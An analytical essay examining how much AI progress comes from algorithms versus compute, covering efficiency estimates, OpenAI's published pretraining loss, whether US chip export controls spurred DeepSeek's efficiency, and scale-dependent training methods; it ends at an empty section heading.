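Developers can use algorithmic progress to build a model more capable than any before it, which is frontier progress, or to match last year's best model with less compute, which is catch-up progress. Scher's method measures only catch-up progress, since it starts from a capability level that some model has already reached.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated both from the same data. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted the equation

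ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β₁ log *C* + *period* + *developer* + *residual*

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, *y* is the model's score, and *C* is training compute. The period term measures improvements that all developers shared, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce" of the title), and the residual is whatever is specific to the individual model.

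A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Any other change that raises them by the same amount is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, so Mertens and colleagues can express every term as a compute-equivalent gain. Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain was a factor of about 3.5 per year, not far from the 2024 estimate. On a mathematics benchmark, the shared gain between the two periods was a factor of 11.

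Differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, so some of that advantage may come from the compute an older model used to generate it. Even within a single company, after allowing for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, and variation this wide makes records fall quickly.

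Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjusting for guessing, a modest score that models had already passed by January 2023. Among ten major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from about 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Because the whole dataset covers 30 months, these falls amount to at least 4.8-fold and 36-fold a year.

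Mertens and colleagues give compute a much bigger role at the frontier, attributing 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute used. In their calculations, scaling alone could account for all of the improvement from the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate.

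That comparison probably overstates the case for compute. Llama 2 70B was not really at the frontier, because OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Mertens and colleagues also put the growth in the top model's training compute at nearly 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B took about 8×10²³ FLOP (6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens), so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4×10²⁷, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute would have risen only about 13-fold in the 19 months between the two releases. Compared on a logarithmic scale with the 7.5-fold shared gain, that growth would account for about 56% of the improvement, before counting any company's own techniques. Compute would still contribute more than the shared gain, but by a much smaller margin than in the original comparison.

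Set side by side, the estimates fall into a pattern:

| Estimate | Years | What the researchers followed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public data and recipes, in small training runs | 1.9 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss across many models | 2.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared gain | 2022–2025 | Average performance for a given amount of compute | 3.5 |
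| Mertens and colleagues, least compute | 2022–2025 | Cheapest model to reach a modest score | at least 4.8 to 36 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model to reach each of several levels | 16 to 60 |

Most estimates of how fast typical efficiency improves fall between twofold and fourfold a year, and estimates that follow the cheapest model are several times higher. Epoch AI's guess of tenfold lies between them. The higher estimates, though noisy, are the better guide to how soon a capability will fall below a fixed threshold. They are a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve without more compute, because most of the savings they measure came from reproducing what larger models could already do. Mertens and colleagues come closer to answering that question, but they studied years when leading developers could usually buy more compute and so had less need to find out how far better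 methods alone would take them.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All of these estimates rely on what outsiders can piece together. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the company's own measurements of pretraining loss for its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

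The figures are in log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A perfect predictor would score zero. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models gave the right token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

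Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, which covers 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Does this mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast? A little algebra suggests not. Under a standard scaling law, the part of the loss above the floor, *L* − *E*, is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −α. The yearly fall in loss is then

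α × (*L* − *E*) × growth rate of effective compute

with the growth rate taken as a continuous one. As models improve, *L* − *E* shrinks, so steady growth in effective compute produces smaller and smaller falls. For the falls to become seven times as large, the growth rate must rise at least sevenfold, provided that α and *E* stay the same. Had OpenAI's effective compute been growing 15-fold a year before 2026, as the industry-wide trends would suggest, it would now be growing 15⁷-fold, or about 170 million-fold, which is absurd. Had it been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now be growing about 17-fold, which is close to the ordinary pace. On this reasoning, much of the sevenfold ratio reflects how little OpenAI's base models improved before the break.

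The individual data points fit that reading. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls between 2022 and early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

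In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gave an explanation along these lines and called it the "null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. If OpenAI solved its pretraining problems around then, it could apply all the improvements it had accumulated and use a stock of chips that had grown in the meantime. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for more than one increase in scale if the runs overlapped. On this account, the steep fall comes from a backlog and should level off once the backlog is used up.

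Alternatively, research may have sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do some of it. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, more than growth in compute, are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Pachocki expects that many advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, but that forecast is not evidence about what caused the break in early 2026. Both explanations may be partly true.

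The break could also be partly an artefact, a possibility the philosopher Toby Ord has raised, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. This could distort the per-token averages in the flat stretch but would not by itself produce a sudden fall in 2026. Recent models may also train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code, whatever their general ability. Ivanov found that switching between code and ordinary web text made little difference to the trend among open models, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's trend.

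OpenAI's loss has departed from its earlier trend, but two broader capability indices, including Epoch AI's, have not. A METR note of December 2026, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. Loss doesn't capture this gain because it scores the prediction of one token at a time. Kaplan (2026), who published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in reply to OpenAI, likewise stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

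Even a perfectly measured loss would not show how much of an improvement came from compute and how much from better algorithms, because loss depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose OpenAI's effective compute rose a hundredfold between two models. The company could have used a hundred times as much compute with the same methods, the same compute with methods a hundred times as efficient, or ten times as much compute with methods ten times as efficient. All three would give the same point on OpenAI's chart. A halt in compute growth would have prevented the whole improvement in the first case, but might not have prevented any of it in the second.

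Knowing each model's training compute would settle much of this. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay further along the same curve as their predecessors, the extra compute would explain the fall. If they lay well below that curve, OpenAI would have found better methods or better data, though perhaps only after using much more compute on experiments to find them.

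## Whether scarce hardware moves effort into algorithms

People usually look for ways to use less of something when it becomes expensive. The second step of the argument is that developers will likewise move their effort into algorithms if hardware stalls. Economists have debated the general claim since the 1930s, and it holds only under certain conditions. US export controls on China are a rough test of whether it holds for AI.

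### When scarcity encourages innovation

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", particularly of methods that use less of whatever has become more expensive. Economic historians have used the same idea to explain why the United States, where workers were scarce, mechanised faster than Britain in the nineteenth century.

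In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2009) shows that scarcity encourages technical advances if the new technology makes an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable, as when a machine takes over a worker's tasks. Scarcity discourages advances if the technology complements the input, making an extra unit more valuable. His earlier paper, *Directed Technical Change*, describes two opposing forces. The price effect favours innovations that help with scarce inputs, because those inputs are expensive. The market size effect favours innovations for abundant inputs, because there is more of them to use an innovation on.

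Both forces affect how much a better algorithm is worth to an AI developer. An algorithm that saves 1% of compute is worth about 1% of the total value of the developer's compute. Suppose a developer's chips are worth $100 million a year to it, and it loses half of them. If each remaining chip becomes three times as valuable, the total rises to $150 million, and the 1% saving is worth $1.5 million instead of $1 million. If each becomes only one and a half times as valuable, the total falls to $75 million, and the saving is worth $750,000.

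So the incentive to improve algorithms depends on how badly the developer needs the compute it has lost. A company that must match a rival's model or serve existing customers can't easily manage with less, so it will work hard to save compute. One that mainly uses compute to pursue new opportunities may just pursue fewer of them.

Acemoglu finds that, under fairly weak conditions, scarcity always tilts technology towards the inputs that remain plentiful, but the resulting methods may be more or less advanced than the ones developers would otherwise have found. A hardware shortage may also slow AI research itself, since experiments need compute, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

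### What DeepSeek did under export controls

The controls that began in October 2022 made advanced chips scarcer for Chinese developers than for American ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Llama. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

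Much of the saving comes from sparse models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts and uses six of them for each token, plus one shared by all tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes software that overlaps calculation with communication between chips, so processors spend less time waiting for data, which is especially useful when the links between chips are slow.

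DeepSeek has also compressed attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. A standard model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and uses all of them to produce each new token. V4-Pro mostly alternates between two kinds of layer that need less compute and memory. One kind merges the stored numbers for every four tokens into one entry, then uses only the 1,024 entries that look most relevant. The other merges every 128 tokens and uses all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the stored numbers.

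Low-precision arithmetic saves more. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers, and V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits each, where 16 had long been standard. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September report, describes a model that extends 4-bit storage to the attention memory and shares much of that memory between layers. The main part of the attention memory takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. At the rate of DeepSeek's first model, a million tokens would take 437 times as much, or nearly all the memory of five H100s.

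The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a rough idea of how much compute went into pretraining each model:

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ |
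| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3×10²⁴ |

DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash is comparable to the base version of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. V4.1-Flash uses about a third as many parameters for each token it generates, but it trained on more text, so its pretraining used a little under half as much compute. That is still a large gain for models released in the same year, and DeepSeek credits part of it to better data.

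DeepSeek became more efficient between V3 and V4-Pro, but the table also shows that the compute used in its largest run roughly tripled. At V3's speed and price, V4-Pro would have taken about 8 million chip-hours and cost about $16 million.

### Whether developers with more chips were less efficient

DeepSeek's record would show that scarcity causes efficiency only if developers with plenty of chips had found fewer savings. The elevenfold gap between V3 and Llama is weak evidence of this because Llama is a poor stand-in for American developers in general. Meta had deliberately chosen a conventional design that uses every parameter on every token. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*, V3's efficiency is roughly in line with the long-run trend of threefold a year. At that rate an elevenfold gain takes a little over two years, but Llama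 3.1 was only five months older than V3. If Epoch AI is right, Llama was well behind the trend when it came out.

Gaps of this size are also common among developers who face no export controls. Mertens and colleagues found wider gaps between models from a single company. In their data, Microsoft has a much larger advantage than DeepSeek, though synthetic text may account for some of Microsoft's advantage.

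Many of the methods that DeepSeek refined came from companies with far more chips. Researchers had proposed mixtures of experts by 1991, and Google made them work in large language models. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Google model that trained about seven times faster than a conventional one using the same compute per token. OpenAI researchers published a form of sparse attention in 2019. V4.1-Flash's overall layout builds on a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

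Companies with many chips have a reason to make their algorithms more efficient. If a chip is worth the same to everyone, a 1% saving in compute is worth ten times as much to a developer with ten times as many chips. These companies also change their research direction without a chip shortage forcing them to, as OpenAI did when it turned to reasoning methods and trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

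Chinese and American developers are difficult to compare fairly because leading American developers publish much less about their designs than DeepSeek does. Counting published techniques would make Chinese developers look more inventive even if everyone were improving efficiency at the same rate. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, were also both founded in 2023, after the controls began, so there is no earlier record for checking whether they became more efficient when chips became scarce.

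The controls have also had gaps. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model. Chinese companies could rent such chips without importing them. So the experiment compares developers who had many chips with developers who had fewer and found them harder to get. It is weak evidence of what happens when nobody can get more.

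On the available evidence, the simpler explanation is that all AI developers seek efficiency. Scarcity may have led Chinese developers to adopt some methods sooner or take them further, but the evidence doesn't show that they improved efficiency faster than Google or OpenAI did.

### What Chinese developers say limits them

The people running these companies mostly describe the shortage as a handicap. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

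At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much compute as China, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Lin said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba uses most of its own to deliver existing products. Lin also thought that richer companies waste chips on training runs that turn out not to be useful. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin added that the shortage forces Chinese teams to optimise their algorithms and infrastructure in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

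Lin's account is the best direct testimony for induced innovation, but it is seriously qualified. Lin says the shortage encourages engineers to save compute on existing models but leaves them too little to explore new ones. Lin did not expect the first effect to outweigh the second. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%.

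Several of these companies raised a lot of money in 2026, so their behaviour that year gives a fairly good idea of what they would have done with more chips. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes developers moving further into very large models despite the restrictions. By August, Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had reached about 3 trillion parameters, after Moonshot turned from a strategy based on distillation and reinforcement learning to larger-scale pretraining. DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) were building data centres that would draw around a gigawatt. DeepSeek's first outside funding round was worth about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), and according to notes from an investor meeting, Liang hoped to spend the new money within six months.

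These developers seem to have treated efficiency as a stopgap until they could scale up. If the shortage had convinced them that algorithms could replace compute, they would have had less reason to buy so much of it.

### Why efficiency can raise spending on compute

The same thing happens outside China. Epoch AI argues that better algorithms tend to increase spending on compute, for two reasons. Developers can expect a better model from a very large training run, which makes such runs more attractive. Better algorithms also make AI services cheaper, so customers use more of them, often in place of human labour.

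Whether total compute use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, so a unit of effective compute costs a third as much. If each 1% fall in price raises demand by about 1.5%, users will want 3^1.5, or 5.2, times as much effective compute. Supplying it takes 5.2 ÷ 3, or 1.7, times as many FLOP as before. If each 1% fall in price raises demand by only about 0.5%, users will want 1.7 times as much effective compute, and FLOP use falls by about 40%.

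Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Efficiency therefore didn't stop spending from growing, but we can't conclude that it caused the growth, because AI was also becoming useful for many more things, partly thanks to the extra compute.

In the United States, computing grew from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 as it became cheaper. After the dot-com crash its share shrank, although prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests the market had become saturated, since a second smartphone adds little to the first. It expects AI to avoid saturation if AI systems can do many people's jobs. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on hardware would have a lot of room to grow.

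A strong rebound counts against the claim that scarcity pushes developers towards algorithms. If demand for compute is very responsive to price, a modest rise in the value of each chip is enough to make users give up a lot of compute. This happened in the earlier example, where the total value of the developer's compute fell from $100 million to $75 million and saving 1% of it became less rewarding. A developer with a large rebound when algorithms improve is therefore unlikely to have a much stronger incentive to improve them when chips run short.

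The effect may differ between developers, however. A company trying to match a rival's model needs a fairly fixed amount of effective compute, so a hardware shortage should give it more reason to find algorithms that need less hardware. This fits DeepSeek better than it fits the leading developers, since DeepSeek's V4 report puts it three to six months behind the frontier.

### Direction and speed

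Some evidence suggests that the controls changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on areas such as model compression and more efficient fine-tuning and inference. They also counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for Chinese developers and by 0.012 for American ones.

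These are correlations, and the release of ChatGPT may also explain them. OpenAI released it less than two months after the first controls and did not offer it in China. Chinese developers would have had good reason to work on open models they could run themselves even if Nvidia had been free to sell them anything. Still, the shift is in the direction Acemoglu's theory predicts, and it fits DeepSeek's unusual effort to reduce memory use and communication between chips.

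If anything, the evidence on speed points the other way. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that demand for Kimi K3 was so high in July 2026 that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek warned that it could serve V4 only at limited capacity until Huawei shipped enough of its new chips. By November, Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) found that Chinese companies were updating their models more slowly and turning to application suites and the software around their models to keep growing, so the effort they shifted went largely into products.

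A US rule announced that month was about to make the shortage worse. It requires an export licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute. At 30% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would take about 16 months to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. KIberblick cites insiders who say Moonshot might need a year or more between leading models, instead of six months, if it lost all its foreign compute.

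Slower releases don't prove that research into algorithms has slowed, since the companies may lack the chips to train what they have designed. Parrack estimates, however, that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one may do research about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that they can do so more easily in AI research than economists have found for other kinds of work, which would make the gap in research speed smaller.

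The second premise therefore holds only in a weak form. A shortage of chips probably changes which algorithms developers work on, but there is no good evidence that it makes algorithms improve faster overall. Even the weak form may not fully apply to a worldwide stall. DeepSeek could build on methods that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had developed with plentiful compute, but if chips ran short everywhere, there would be no better-supplied laboratories to borrow from.

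## Whether efficiency gains persist when training runs stop growing

If training runs stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow too. Some methods save the same proportion of compute in a run of any size, but the compute-equivalent gain from a scale-dependent innovation changes with the size of the run, usually growing with it. The more of past progress that came from scale-dependent innovations, the more a stall in training compute would slow algorithmic progress.

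### Parallel and diverging curves

Each training method gives a roughly straight, downward-sloping line when its loss, minus the minimum that no model can beat, is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. A better method may shift the line to the left without changing its slope. It then saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so a method that saves a factor of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP also saves a factor of 3 at 10²⁵. If the new line is steeper, the factor saved grows with compute.

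How fast it grows depends on the slopes. Suppose that loss above the minimum is proportional to *C*^(−α₁) with the old method and *C*^(−α₂) with the new one, where *C* is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute-equivalent gain ∝ *C*^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

with *C* now meaning the compute used with the new method. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant. If the new slope is 20% steeper, every tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

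When a training method's efficiency advantage grows with the size of the run, a developer who adopts it gets a larger gain from each larger run without further innovation. Once runs stop growing, the gain from that method stays constant.

### Where the past gains came from

The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions responsible. They started with a small Transformer, the attention-based kind of network behind nearly all current language models. In experiments known as ablations, they swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

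Most of the components saved little compute. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, saved a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) saved 1.17.

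The gains also did not multiply. Multiplying the separate results for four of the components gives 3.55, but reverting all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. The researchers suggest that a Ford Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. For the same reason, swapping out one component at a time can exaggerate its value.

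They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared the slopes. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. By the formula above, the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope.

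Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute for a larger model. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice loses more efficiency as runs get larger. Under the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the loss of efficiency is a factor of 3.7 for a run of 1.3×10²² FLOP and about 46 for one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

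They extended these results to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change since 2012 | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, which is 2.1-fold a year. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in ten years.

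The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A laboratory could train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, only larger, without inventing anything new. Its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though it stayed about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. That apparent growth would end immediately if the training runs stopped getting larger.

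Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same results to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if training compute had stayed constant. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7, and the annual gain 1.9-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Almost all of even this smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress would have been much slower in years without a change of that size.

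### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments were tiny, and the final versions took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. Applying the results to 2023 compute budgets means extending the LSTM's line by about five orders of magnitude, and over that distance a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

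The slopes could be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published very little on scaling up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have closed some of the gap. The amount of scale dependence may also vary with scale, according to Epoch AI. Two lines that diverge between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP might not keep diverging at the same rate up to 10²².

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixtures of experts but assumed a constant 2-fold gain based on earlier research, which probably makes scale dependence look too small. Forethought cites two later papers that find the gain grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

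The study also leaves out post-training, which reasoning models depend on, and has no experiments on data, the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's small runs. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce that success, but it finds no conclusive evidence. Some data methods may even become less useful as scale increases. In one paper Forethought mentions, filtering the training text helped small runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter.

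The two big changes, the Transformer (2017) and the Chinchilla result (2022), show that a few steep improvements can dominate a decade of progress. But they are too old to show how steep the improvements of 2025 and 2026 were, which are the ones a stall beginning now would affect.

### Methods that work at any scale

Sanderson and colleagues sort methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. From published results, they estimate that among the compute-dependent methods, the Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50, mixtures of experts by 7 to 11, and sparse attention by about 5 to 7. Their compute-independent examples gave much smaller gains, with layer normalisation and rotary embeddings (a newer way to encode word order) at about 1.7 each.

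They also trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each version ran for 50,000 steps, and they compared how many steps it took to reach a given loss:

| Method | Type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
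| Both, with faster attention software | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Multi-query attention, which stores fewer numbers for each earlier token, and sparse attention both had gains below 1 in the smaller model and roughly 1 in the larger one.

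Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if compute froze, because compute-independent methods would still work. Their experiment gives this only modest support. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain kept shrinking, little would be left in a frontier model, but two sizes are too few to tell whether it would. The choice of methods also limits the result. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that the team picked algorithms that kept reappearing across families of models, and left out a full mixture of experts because it was too much to implement and test.

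Both studies nonetheless find that the largest gains depend on compute. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that a freeze would not stop progress, which is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' emphasis that a freeze could slow it substantially.

### Progress on eight chips

In a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a set loss, about that of the smallest GPT-2, as quickly as possible. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reports that nearly 100 records cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds. That is a 68-fold speedup in under two and a half years on the same number of chips.

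Most of the records since January 2025 each cut the time by less than 3%. Contestants used lower-precision arithmetic, adjusted the batch size, rewrote low-level code or installed a newer version of the software. These changes cut the time from 214 seconds to 68, roughly a twofold gain each year. Then one record in 2026, which came from combining several larger changes, cut the time by 41%.

In October 2026 Brunborg cut it again, from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The new method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. During training, the model receives the most likely next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the hints reduced the loss from a range of 3.4 to 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the overall gain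 came from common phrases.

This is a real saving under the competition's rules, but it may not carry over to large models. A frontier model learns most common phrases from its trillions of training tokens, so a table of them would add less. Looking up a quotation also lowers the loss without necessarily improving a model's reasoning. Other ideas from the competition have proved useful at scale. Moonshot trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, an optimizer first developed for the speedrun.

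The speedrun keeps the winning run small, but it doesn't limit how much compute contestants use to look for improvements. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt by AI agents at a related contest, which counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 H200 hours, and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Steady progress at a fixed model size can therefore still use a lot of compute.

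### What a stall would take away

If the results of Gundlach and colleagues hold at the frontier, developers whose training runs stopped growing would lose both the extra compute and the rising efficiency gains that methods they already use deliver at larger scales. New methods could still help, but only by as much compute as they save at the size where runs stopped growing.

Scale dependence also means that developers with large budgets get more from the same published method than developers with small ones. Forethought infers that a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold up better than the usual estimate of a threefold yearly efficiency gain suggests, because that estimate includes savings that appear only in larger runs.

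Forethought also gives a reason why progress might slow less than the historical figures imply. Larger runs make new kinds of methods worthwhile, and researchers need time to find them. If growth stopped at today's scale, many methods that are worthwhile at that scale could still be undiscovered. The past record of small runs is little evidence of how many there are.

### Davidson's reply

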